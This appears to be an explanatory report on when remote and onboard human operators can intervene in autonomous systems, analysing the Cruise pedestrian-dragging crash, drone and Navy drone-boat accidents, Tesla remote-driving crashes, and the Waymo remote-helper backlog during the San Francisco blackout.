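| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| +0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | braking |
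| +1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| +1.83 | It moves off again, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| +5.8 | A fault monitor orders a stop | slowing |
| +8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest | 0 |

The Nissan's driver braked only after hitting her and then fled. The police judged that driver most at fault and also cited the pedestrian. Smith worried that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" had become shorthand for the event, because the phrase leaves out the driver who hit her first. But no human driver was involved in what the robotaxi did after its first stop.

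### Three errors about position

At the moment of impact, the software misidentified the woman's location, the car's location and the part of the car that had hit her.

The sensors had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute. Within a second of the Nissan hitting her, the tracking became intermittent, and the software last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. The robotaxi braked because it detected something in the space ahead. By then she was so close to the bumper that the lidar (laser sensors that measure distance) could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. As a result, the software misjudged her position.

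After a collision, the software uses the latest tracked position to work out which side of the car was hit. Because that position was wrong, the software recorded a side impact instead of a frontal one. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact. After a side impact, it would make an "outermost lane stop", a milder response in which the car moves out of traffic before stopping.

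The car was already in the outermost lane, with only a cycle lane to its right, so the manoeuvre should not have moved it. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not accept the spot as a stopping place. Exponent called the side-impact error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. By Exponent's account, though, the drag seems to have needed both errors, because with a correct map the software would have accepted the car's position.

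The collision software treated everything that was not a vehicle as a "vulnerable road user", meaning a person outside a vehicle. The car drove on even though, under its own rules, whatever it had hit counted as a person, so recognising her as a pedestrian would not have helped.

The left side camera could see the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout the drag. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. Her body resisted the motion enough to trigger the traction control, and two seconds later the left rear wheel's rotation differed so much from the others' that the fault monitor ordered a stop. According to Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the system had diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor. Without that wrong diagnosis, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

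Exponent found no evidence that a hardware failure or software fault contributed. Apart from the map, the parts seem to have worked as designed.

### Whether the car could have stopped sooner

Cruise said in a blog post that its car "unavoidably" struck the woman. The company's deputy general counsel had prepared a similar answer for federal regulators, stating that nobody could reasonably expect the Nissan to hit the pedestrian and send her over the car into the robotaxi's lane. Luu reproduces that answer.

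Exponent was more guarded, concluding that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted when the Nissan struck her. It still listed the software's failure to anticipate that collision as a contributing factor. Exponent found that almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the software's predicted paths for the two were already consistent with a collision, but the software considered only whether either would enter the robotaxi's own path.

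Exponent's own braking figure suggests otherwise. The firm calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if its software had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to register the collision in the next lane and start braking. That is a long time for a computer with both the Nissan and the pedestrian in view. Cruise redacted most of the pages around the calculation, and they may contain a reason for the conclusion.

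The conclusion is easier to defend for human drivers. Exponent allowed them 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest would have braked within 2.1 seconds. Glare or the car's roof pillar might also have hidden the Nissan's impact from them.

Koopman argued that the car had time to avoid her completely if it had responded at once to her presence in its lane. If that time starts when she landed, the software would have had to command braking at that instant, with no margin for delay. His case is stronger if the time starts at the Nissan's impact or at its hard braking about a second before the robotaxi hit her. He pointed out that the software in effect lost track of a pedestrian whom a car had just hit a few feet away.

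He also criticised the robotaxi's speed. It had accelerated by 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds the woman was crossing its lane, because the software predicted she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other care.

A rough calculation from the published speeds suggests that if the robotaxi had stayed at 13.5 mph, its speed when she left its lane, it would have been about 13 m away when she landed, instead of 6.55 m. With the same braking, it would have had about 1.5 seconds to react instead of none. According to Exponent, most drivers respond to an obvious hazard straight ahead within that time.

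Koopman's argument benefits from hindsight. Drivers often speed up once somebody has cleared their lane, and a robotaxi that braked for every pedestrian who paused in the next lane would create other dangers. In August 2024 Cruise recalled 1,194 units whose software could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, according to the recall listing *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024). But collisions a few feet away are much rarer than pedestrians pausing, so braking only for those collisions would cause far fewer needless stops.

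### What the remote staff could have done

The robotaxi stood still for 0.05 seconds, too short a time for anyone to intervene. It moved off 1.83 seconds after the impact. In the earlier worked example, the link delay and an attentive operator's reaction together took 1.9 seconds, so a remote operator already watching this car would probably have been too late.

Nobody was watching the car continuously. The control room first received a three-second clip with sound, which Luu says began immediately after the collision. Such a clip could not have been complete until more than a second after the car moved off. Mathews also reports that the car had begun to pull over before the clip appeared on the agents' screens.

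Staff may have seen part of the dragging. Koopman writes that they connected to the car's video and sound within five seconds of the impact. One agent later recalled seeing the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and hearing bumps, and another recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side". The only record of these accounts is a set of notes that a Cruise employee took more than a week later. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two agents after Cruise had laid off much of its staff. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

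Whether remote operators could have cut the drag short depends partly on how long it lasted. Exponent's timeline puts it at about 7 seconds (8.8 − 1.83), which means the car averaged only 2 mph over the 20 feet. Dividing the distance by the car's top speed of 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s) gives 1.8 seconds, too short for a remote command to make a difference, but that figure is less reliable because the car can have been near its top speed only briefly.

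If an agent had connected five seconds after the impact and needed the same 1.9 seconds as in the example, the command would have reached the car at 6.9 seconds, after the fault monitor had ordered a stop at 5.8 seconds. With the two to three seconds that Exponent allows for a surprise at night, it would have arrived even later. An agent who was already watching when the car moved off might have got a command through at about 3.7 seconds and shortened the drag. If the fault monitor had not stepped in, even a late command would have helped, since the car would take about nine seconds to travel 100 feet at 7.7 mph.

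Remote assistance (RA) agents also had to understand what they were seeing. These cars normally pulled over after a minor collision, so the movement alone was not a sign of trouble. The agents' usual work was to suggest routes, and it is unclear whether they could stop a moving car at once. In a message that Luu reproduces, Cruise's chief operating officer, Gil West, wrote that the car had moved one or two lengths "before RA connection" and was looking for a place to pull over "before e-stop hit". The "e-stop" could have been a remote command, but Exponent's data suggest it was the car's own response to the wheel fault.

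The timing rules out that a person approved the pullover, though Quinn Emanuel's statement that remote assistance had called the accident a "minor collision" might suggest it. Meeting notes in Luu's account describe the movement as an automatic collision response.

A driver on board would have been much better placed to respond, since people in a car can feel it run over something. Exponent concluded that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds would have pressed the brake before the car moved off. Koopman thought Cruise had probably removed its safety drivers too early.

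### Six hours from the control room to the managers

Remote staff saw at least part of the event within seconds, but the information took all night to reach the people in charge. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team classified it as minor. Contractors at the scene noted blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths behind the car, and one took more than 100 photographs. The company raised the incident to its most serious level after two hours. It then issued a press statement that did not mention the dragging, which its drafters did not yet know about.

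At 3.45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash, Matt Wood, an engineering director, looked at the remote assistance data and told colleagues in a chat channel that the car had driven on after stopping. The full video had been ready since 2.14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6.28 a.m. Until 10 October, nobody appears to have asked the remote agents what they had seen.

This delay mattered for the rest of the fleet because every car ran the same collision software. Here people had time to act as Scharre's circuit breaker. At midday on 3 October, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. West and the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, knew about the dragging by then and refused. They judged that the cars' overall safety record did not justify a shutdown, and Vogt called the accident an "edge case". Cruise's employees did not mention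 the dragging when they briefed state and federal regulators that day. California suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise then stopped its cars nationwide.

### Moving aside or staying still

Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, because a stationary car in a traffic lane may cause a second crash and can hold up buses and ambulances. Mathews reports that San Francisco had complained repeatedly about disabled Cruise cars blocking traffic. Koopman suggested that such criticism may have encouraged Cruise to get its cars moving quickly after a collision.

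Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman pointed out that the term sounds safer than it is, because it means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and reaching that state may itself be dangerous. The manoeuvre is safe only if nobody is under the car or in its way. On 2 October it also had almost no benefit, since the car was already beside the cycle lane and ended up 20 feet further along the same street.

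Whether the car should move or stay stopped depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose, for illustration, that dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until help arrives. Moving is then better only if the chance that someone is under the car is less than one in 1,000. When a car has just hit something its software treats as a person, and its sensors cover the area around its bumper poorly, it cannot establish that the chance is that low.

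Cruise recalled its collision software in November 2023. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) lists 950 units, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* dates the affected software from October 2021 to October 2023, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for up to two years. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, quotes Cruise as saying that after some collisions the car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary", for example when it had hit a pedestrian who was low on the ground. Cruise had already installed new software by 9 November (James, 2023, *Cruise updates 950 robotaxis with new collision detection software*). The update was meant to keep the cars stationary in a case like this one.

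The risk of staying put after a collision depends on the place. On a city street with a 25 mph limit, drivers behind have a fair chance of stopping or steering around the car. On a fast road or just beyond a blind bend, a stationary car could cause a worse collision than the one that stopped it. It may also block the ambulance coming for the injured person. Keeping every car still after every impact would mean accepting all of these risks to prevent a rare and terrible one. The illustrative ratio of 1,000 to 1 would therefore be far too high in some places.

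Koopman recommended that after a collision the car wait briefly for remote help and not move until the position of everyone nearby, including anyone underneath, was clear. On 2 October the wait could have been short, because staff connected within about five seconds. Wood told federal regulators that remote assistance could detect a trapped pedestrian. When firefighters arrived, they used the car's link to tell the remote agents to keep it parked. But waiting works only if a remote agent is free to answer and the connection holds, which is doubtful when a whole fleet stops at once.

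## Operators with a working link: a runaway survey drone, Navy drone boats and Tesla robotaxis

An operator can lose control even when the connection holds. This happened with a survey drone in England in 2019, a United States Navy drone boat in June 2025, and three Tesla robotaxis between July 2025 and May 2026. The drone's pilot repeatedly sent a command that the drone could not carry out. The boat received a command that apparently nobody had meant to send, and the robotaxis' remote drivers steered them into obstacles.

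### The survey drone at Wallsend

On 13 December 2019, two pilots were surveying a construction site in Wallsend, in north-east England, with a DJI M600 Pro, a six-rotor drone that weighed 12.8 kg with its camera. One pilot held the controller and the other stood nearby as an observer. The drone was supposed to take off, follow a preset route and land automatically, and three earlier flights that day had gone smoothly. The fullest account is *DJI M600 Pro* (2020), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB).

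At about 65 feet (20 m) above the ground, the drone stopped climbing and the controller displayed a GPS-compass error. The drone began to drift with the wind at about 13 knots (6.7 m/s). The pilot selected return-to-home several times, but the drone did not respond. Within about ten seconds it passed behind a line of trees and both pilots lost sight of it. It crossed an industrial area at a constant altitude while the ground rose beneath it, and 75 seconds after the error it hit the roof of a house and fell into the back garden.

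Nobody was in the garden. The AAIB estimated that even a 2 kg object falling from that height could kill a person in a hard hat.

The controller stayed in radio contact throughout, and the drone would have responded to its joysticks. The pilot never used them.

### Why return-to-home did nothing

To fly home, a drone needs data on its position, its heading and the location of home. The M600 used GPS, motion sensors and a magnetic compass for this. At Wallsend, the compass heading did not match the heading calculated from GPS. DJI, the manufacturer, attributed the mismatch to compass interference. Investigators never found the source, but when the pilot launched a second drone to look for the first, the second drone's controller also showed an interference warning.

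Disabling return-to-home in this situation is a defensible design, because trying to return with a bad compass could be worse than not trying. If a drone flies at a steady speed but its heading is wrong by some angle, it approaches home at its speed multiplied by the cosine of that angle. An error of 60° halves its progress, 90° sends it sideways, and 180° sends it directly away from home.

With GPS and a good compass, the M600 can hover in one place without help. Its fallback was to switch to "attitude mode", in which it stays level and holds its altitude but drifts with the wind unless someone steers. Doing nothing had therefore become dangerous. The emergency command relied on the same sensors whose failure had caused the emergency, which made this a common-mode failure.

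To regain control, the pilot had to realise that the mode had changed, give up on return-to-home and push a joystick against the drift. The joysticks move a drone relative to its nose, so the pilot also had to see which way it was facing. The procedure in the survey company's manual was to call out the mode, hold a hover, check for control and then land. The AAIB considered a safe landing unlikely once the drone was behind the trees, because the area was built-up and the pilot could no longer judge the drone's position, heading or height. The pilot therefore had about ten seconds to recover the drone safely, although it did not crash until 75 seconds had passed.

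The second of the five conditions for a useful intervention was the first to fail. The pilot saw the error message and responded quickly, but misjudged which commands would still work.

A few weeks earlier, the same pilot had landed the same drone safely after a GPS problem put it into attitude mode. That time the pilot was already flying with the joysticks, so did not have to take over suddenly. The contrast fits Bainbridge's argument that taking over is hard for someone who has only been monitoring, although it is only one pilot and two flights. Both pilots had trained in attitude mode in 2018 and had taken an extra day of training that their permit did not require. They had not practised emergencies since then, and most of their flights were automated.

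### Practice, warnings and a better fallback

The AAIB recommended that the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, require commercial drone operators to practise emergencies routinely and to specify how their pilots would keep up their manual skills. Until then, pilots had needed only two hours of flying in the previous three months to renew a permit, and those hours could be fully automated. According to its *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* (2020), the CAA accepted the recommendation and issued a safety notice that "strongly recommends" such practice. It also told companies that their manuals would need to include a practice schedule, and briefed its inspectors to check. The AAIB rated this response adequate in *DJI M600 PRO Wallsend, Tyne and Wear 13 Dec 2019 Accident* (2020).

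Practice does not help a pilot who is looking away from the drone. An AAIB (2022) summary describes a similar accident in Rugby in November 2021. A pilot working without an observer looked down to read two messages on his controller, one of which was an instruction to resume manual flying because the drone had lost its heading reference. When he looked up, he could not find the drone. Return-to-home did not work, the link later failed, and the drone came down in a tree. A spoken warning such as "no return-to-home, fly by hand" would have given him the same information without making him look away.

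The company could also change the fallback, for example by having the drone land immediately. At an assumed descent rate of 3 m/s, the Wallsend drone would have descended 20 m in under seven seconds and drifted about 45 m, which might have kept it on the construction site. But landing wherever the drone happens to be is dangerous over a crowd or a road, so the company would have to decide before each flight whether the ground below was suitable.

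### Sydney, where the joysticks did not work either

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated a drone accident in Sydney on 15 January 2021. About a second after a DJI Inspire 2 took off at Darling Harbour, magnetic interference disrupted its compass. The drone pitched forward and accelerated to 94 km/h. It received the pilot's joystick inputs throughout the flight but did not respond to them, so training pilots simply to reach for the joysticks would not have prevented the accident. The drone shattered a hotel window about 330 m away, and flying glass slightly injured the guest inside.

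The M600 had switched to attitude mode by itself. After compass interference, the Inspire 2 would do the same only if its cameras and other vision sensors were also unavailable. Those sensors were working, so the Inspire 2 stayed in a mode that relied on the faulty compass. DJI told investigators that the pilot could have regained control by switching to attitude mode manually. The pilot had little time to work this out, because at full speed the drone could cover 330 m in less than 13 seconds.

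Return-to-home would have failed here too, because it needed the compass. The Inspire 2 could also start it automatically if the link from the pilot's controller dropped, but the link never did. The emergency procedure's last resort was to shut down the motors with the control sticks. The pilot did not recall trying this, and the ATSB could not tell whether it would have worked. The shutdown command also had to pass through the faulty flight controller, so it was not an external stop.

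DJI later added guidance on attitude mode to its manuals. A single switch that always puts the drone into attitude mode and gives the pilot joystick control would be easier to use in an emergency, because the pilot would not first have to work out which mode the drone was in.

### The Navy boat that started its engine under tow

On 23 June 2025, support boats were towing drone boats out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a Navy test. One drone boat's engine started, and the drone boat accelerated past the support boat towing it and capsized the support boat. Rescuers recovered the support boat's captain from the water, and he declined medical attention.

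Naval Information Warfare Systems Command gave the official account in a short statement, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. According to preliminary findings, the boat had "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy paused the activity for a safety review and said it was adding safety procedures. It did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the command came from a person or a malfunction, and it would not confirm the type of boat.

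The Navy's statement does not identify who sent the command, but The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes it to "a human participant". David Jeans of Reuters quotes no official on the cause, but his unnamed source, who had direct knowledge of the matter, blamed a combination of human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software.

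Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), gives the most specific account of the accident. She writes that investigators traced it to an operator on the dock, who had accidentally sent a message disabling a safety lock meant to keep the boat out of autonomous mode until it was well out at sea. L3Harris, the contractor that supplied the boat's autonomy software, said that the operator who caused the problem did not work for the company. L3Harris was therefore blaming a person on the record, but it had an interest in doing so.

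A human slip is therefore the most likely cause, though the Navy has not confirmed it. It may not be the only cause, because disabling the lock only made autonomous mode possible, and Manson writes that the mode had "somehow turned on". Jeans's source blamed both people and software, which would explain how the mode came on.

In autonomous mode the drone boat had to keep 80 m away from all other objects. The rule is sensible on the open sea, but the boat could not follow it while tied to another vessel by a tow line that was presumably much shorter. It sped up, slowed down and swung from side to side in front of the towboat until the towboat capsized. Then, for reasons that remain unclear, the drone boat turned and came back at speed. The captain of another towboat put his vessel between the drone boat and the man in the water, and a third boat picked the man up. About three minutes had passed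 since the drone boat first moved.

The captain under threat could see the problem but had no way to command the drone boat, so the fourth condition was not met for him. The working link was on the dock, where someone had used it to send the mistaken command. The captain had three minutes, compared with ten seconds at Wallsend, but the extra time was no use to him without controls.

After the accident, the boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode. Both changes make the same slip less likely, but they would do less for a captain if the boat he was towing had already started moving on its own. He would need a tow line he could release instantly, or an engine cut-off that worked from his own boat. An enemy might exploit a radio cut-off in wartime, but crews could disconnect it once the tow was over.

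### The collision with a stalled boat

In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during another Navy test off California. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. The Maritime Executive identified the boats by their appearance. The stalled boat was identified as a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the second as a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft, made by BlackSea Technologies. The second boat seemed to keep going after riding over the Corsair.

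The videos are good evidence that the collision happened but not of its cause. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment, so the explanation comes only from the same unnamed source. Two other unnamed people told Jeans that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had since paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

This case is weaker evidence about working links than the June accident, because it is not publicly known whether anyone could have commanded the moving boat. The first condition may have failed if everyone was concentrating on the stalled boat. Stopping every boat in an exercise as soon as one breaks down would give people time to deal with it. Automatic collision avoidance would not depend on anybody noticing the danger, but the June accident is a reason to test it in situations its designers did not plan for, including under tow.

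### Three Teslas that crashed under remote control

Tesla has run a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. When a car gets stuck, a remote operator can give it advice or, as a last resort, drive it. Tesla's crash reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration describe three collisions that happened while a remote operator was driving. Tesla withheld the narrative parts of its reports until May 2026, when it released them for 17 crashes.

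Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* describes the first two crashes. In July 2025, a car stopped at the side of a street in Austin and did not continue, so the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote operator took over, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury. In January 2026, another safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator drove the stopped car straight into a construction barricade at 9 mph, scraping a wing and a tyre.

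The third crash was in Houston in May 2026. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, a car needed help to leave a dead-end road. During the attempt it went onto a grassy slope, and the operator kept going until it hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt. Tesla's report of the crash was the first in which it formally listed the driver as remote.

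In both Austin crashes, the software had left the car stationary and an operator then drove it into something. The link must have worked well enough for the cars to follow the operators' steering. It is less clear why the operators crashed. They may not have seen the obstacles (the first condition), misjudged the distance (the second), or braked too late because the video was delayed (the third). Tesla described the Houston stump as "hidden", so the first condition failed there.

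Electrek noted that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports had ended in a collision. Crash reports cover only collisions, so this does not show how often remote driving goes wrong. Three crashes in 30 interventions would be alarming, but three in 30,000 would mean that 99.99% ended without one. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate the rate. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an investigation of seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all of them refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Tesla also gave no figures for its link delay.

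### How much a speed limit helps

In a March 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Tesla's policy director, Karen Steakley, explained the company's restrictions on remote driving. An operator can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at no more than 10 mph. The system also limits acceleration and checks the connection and the car's condition before it accepts commands. The two Austin crashes happened before the letter, so the same limits may not have applied to them, though both cars were travelling below 10 mph.

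Like the earlier worked example, the table is based on a total link delay of 0.4 s, a reaction time of 1.5 s and braking at 5 m/s². The delay is plausible for a robotaxi, since the companies that gave Markey's office average figures reported roughly 0.1 to 0.3 s in each direction.

| Speed | Distance before the brakes act | Total stopping distance | Impact energy compared with 10 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
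| 2 mph | 1.7 m | 1.8 m | 4% |
| 10 mph | 8.5 m | 10.5 m | 100% |
| 25 mph | 21.2 m | 33.7 m | 625% |

The low speeds probably explain why these crashes did so little damage. At 25 mph, the car that hit the barricade would have had almost eight times as much energy. But a 10 mph limit does not prevent collisions, because a remote driver may still need more than 10 m to stop, and a fence beside the road can be much closer. One of the crashes happened at only 2 mph, with an obstacle that the operator could not see.

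Low speed also protects people less than it protects fences and bumpers. The Cruise robotaxi dragged the pedestrian at no more than 7.7 mph, which is within Tesla's limit.

An onboard brake that reacts to obstacles even while a person is driving remotely would address the fence and barricade crashes more directly. Both Austin cars also had a safety monitor on board, who could presumably see the surroundings better than the remote operator. Operators could learn to ask the monitor whether the path is clear before moving the car. This takes only a few seconds, but it won't be possible once Tesla removes the monitors. In Houston, the operator could have stopped once the car was on the grass and sent someone to collect it.

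Steakley defended remote driving as a way to move a car promptly out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo's reply to Markey describes a more limited tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

The lower limit also has a drawback, because it takes longer to move a car out of danger. Moving a car 20 m takes about 22 seconds at 2 mph and 4.5 seconds at 10 mph. The extra time hardly matters on a dead-end street, where an operator could even leave the car in place until help arrives. But 2 mph could be too slow on a railway crossing with a train approaching.

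## Waymo's remote helpers in a blackout and at a school bus, 2025–2026

Waymo's remote staff answer queries from its cars but do not steer them, so they cannot drive a car into a fence as Tesla's operators did. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had about 3,000 driverless taxis in six American cities by February 2026. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, many of its cars sat at junctions without working traffic lights because the remote staff could not answer their queries fast enough. Three weeks later, a car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a query about it, but drove past the bus after a remote helper gave the wrong answer.

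### What the car asks and what the answer changes

When a Waymo car comes across something ambiguous, its software sends a request to a pool of remote helpers, and a free helper certified for that kind of question takes it. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a request to identify which lane is closed by traffic cones in an unusual arrangement. The helper sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional view of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see what led up to the request.

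Some answers have no effect on the driving, such as whether the car's interior is clean. In others, the helper reports that a lane is closed, asks the car to use a particular lane, or draws a suggested path. The software compares the path with what the car's sensors detect and may delay following it or reject it. Waymo's reply to Senator Markey cites a video in which a car waits to follow a helper's path because a cyclist is about to cross it. The software also keeps working on the problem while it waits for an answer, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone responds.

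Helpers do not watch the cars between requests, so they can notice a problem only if the software first detects that something is wrong. They also start each request without knowing what has happened on the journey so far, the same weakness Bainbridge found in operators called in by an alarm. The rewind function partly makes up for this.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers are on duty worldwide at any given time, or one for every 43 cars in the fleet. About half work in Arizona and Michigan, and half in two cities in the Philippines. The median one-way link delay is 0.15 seconds for the American sites and 0.25 seconds for the Philippine ones. The average time from question to answer, including the helper's thinking, is "a matter of seconds". Like the other companies Markey asked, Waymo keeps secret how often its cars send requests, so outsiders can't work out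 how busy the helpers are.

A senior team based entirely in the United States handles collisions and dealings with the police. Waymo designs its cars to pull over after a collision even if a helper hasn't confirmed that one occurred. The same kind of fallback caused harm in the Cruise crash.

### Who is driving

Waymo says that its software always drives and the helpers only advise. It told Markey that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification organisation, audited the programme in 2025 and found that it matched the industry's definition of remote assistance. Koopman disagreed in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, writing that the company has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", though they are not full teleoperators.

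In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith proposed classifying Waymo's cars by what they do while they wait for help. On the scale engineers use, a level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop without a person taking over, while a level 3 car relies on somebody being ready to take over. Smith argued that a car belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it pauses in a live traffic lane, which a human driver would not do, level 3 is arguably the better label.

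The disagreement is partly about which aspect of driving matters. Waymo's software always controls the wheel and the brakes, so a helper could not swerve around a child. But when a stopped car is waiting for a helper to answer yes or no, the helper may be the one deciding whether it goes.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday afternoon, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights in the affected districts went dark. Waymo operated about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

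Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a helper a request for confirmation before crossing. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, and it had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests came in faster than the helpers could answer them, and cars waited at junctions for replies.

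Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to data it gave the state regulator after first calling them a trade secret. The Voice of San Francisco reports that number from a city hearing in March 2026, along with a company spokesperson's statement that just over 800 cars had entered the area. That makes about two stoppages per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 robotaxis, but this looks like the number of stoppages, since Waymo did not have that many cars in the city.

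*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. The stoppages therefore totaled at least 53 hours. The true total is probably much higher, but Waymo declined to tell the city how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

The 7,000 crossings of dark signals are less reassuring given that there was roughly one long stop for every four or five of them, although some of the stops may have happened away from dark signals. Waymo has also not said how many of the crossings a helper confirmed first, so we can't tell from the total how the cars would have managed alone.

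San Francisco's transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), lists at least three cars that hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative describes "a small number of instances" of obstruction.

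City staff could see the stalled cars but, like the towboat captain at Channel Islands Harbor, could move them only by hand. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road, which it did. KQED reports that, by Waymo's count, the company's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, and first responders moved two themselves.

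Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had knocked out the mobile network and cut the cars off from their helpers. Smith suggested that the cars might instead have rejected everything the helpers proposed, or that Waymo might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account of a backlog best fits poor queue management. Patchy mobile coverage could also have contributed by slowing each answer and making the queue longer.

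### How the queue grows

Waymo doesn't publish its request rate or how long its helpers take, so all the numbers in this example are invented. A fleet has 1,000 cars on the road. On a normal day, they send 20 requests a minute that need a person. Fifteen helpers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 30 a minute, which is more than the cars send.

Then the lights fail and the cars send 60 requests a minute. The helpers still clear 30, so the backlog grows by 30 every minute and reaches 300 after ten minutes. A car that sends a request then waits ten minutes while the helpers clear the 300 ahead of it.

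This is an upper bound, because a car that is already waiting asks nothing new. At 60 requests a minute from 1,000 cars, each moving car asks 0.06 times a minute. With B cars waiting, the number of new requests per minute falls to 0.06 × (1,000 − B). The backlog then follows

B = 500 × (1 − e^(−0.06t))

where t is the time in minutes since the lights failed.

| Minutes since the lights failed | Backlog if waiting cars kept asking | Backlog if they ask nothing new | Wait for a new request in the second case |
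|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 226 | 7.5 min |
| 20 | 600 | 349 | 12 min |
| 30 | 900 | 417 | 14 min |
| 60 | 1,800 | 486 | 16 min |

The second backlog levels off at 500 cars, because the 500 cars still driving send requests only as fast as the helpers can clear them. Half the fleet is stopped at any moment, even though every helper is working at full speed.

The link delay hardly matters in this example. At the March hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood pressed Waymo on its reliance on helpers in the Philippines. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, told him that the helpers' location had made no difference in the blackout. That is plausible as far as delay is concerned, because by Waymo's figures their distance adds about 0.2 seconds to a round trip, whereas the queue adds minutes.

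Requests surge in a blackout because one burnt substation causes hundreds of cars to send the same question within the same few hours. Anyone who studied only normal days would miss this and think fifteen helpers were ample. If 1,000 cars got into difficulty independently and together sent an average of 20 requests a minute, the total for any minute would nearly always be between about 11 and 29, and a minute with 60 would practically never happen. Waymo has four sites so that the others can take over if one fails, but this doesn't protect it against a surge in requests, which reaches all four at once.

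### Cars that block one another

A queue of requests can clear even more slowly than this arithmetic suggests when robotaxis block one another. Smith noticed some doing so in pictures of the blackout, and a resident told Fortune that five were crowding the junction outside his home. If a helper answers the third car in a line first, that car cannot move until the two in front have been answered. By then the scene may have changed and the third car may have to request help again, in which case the first answer took up a helper's time without freeing any car.

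Smith argued that a company may have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if its system treats each car as independent. A better queue would prioritize the car at the front of a line of cars, or one blocking a fire engine, even if others had waited longer. Waymo told the city in March that it had since created a form of triage.

### Pausing the service, hiring helpers or asking less

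In the invented example, doubling the number of helpers, taking half of the cars off the road, or having the software request help half as often would each be just enough to keep the backlog from growing. Of these, only taking cars off the road can begin within minutes, unless extra helpers are already on standby.

Koopman told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and he did not think the cars' software had failed. Waymo replied at the hearing that it had kept running so that riders could reach their destinations, and that the electricity company had been too optimistic about when power would return.

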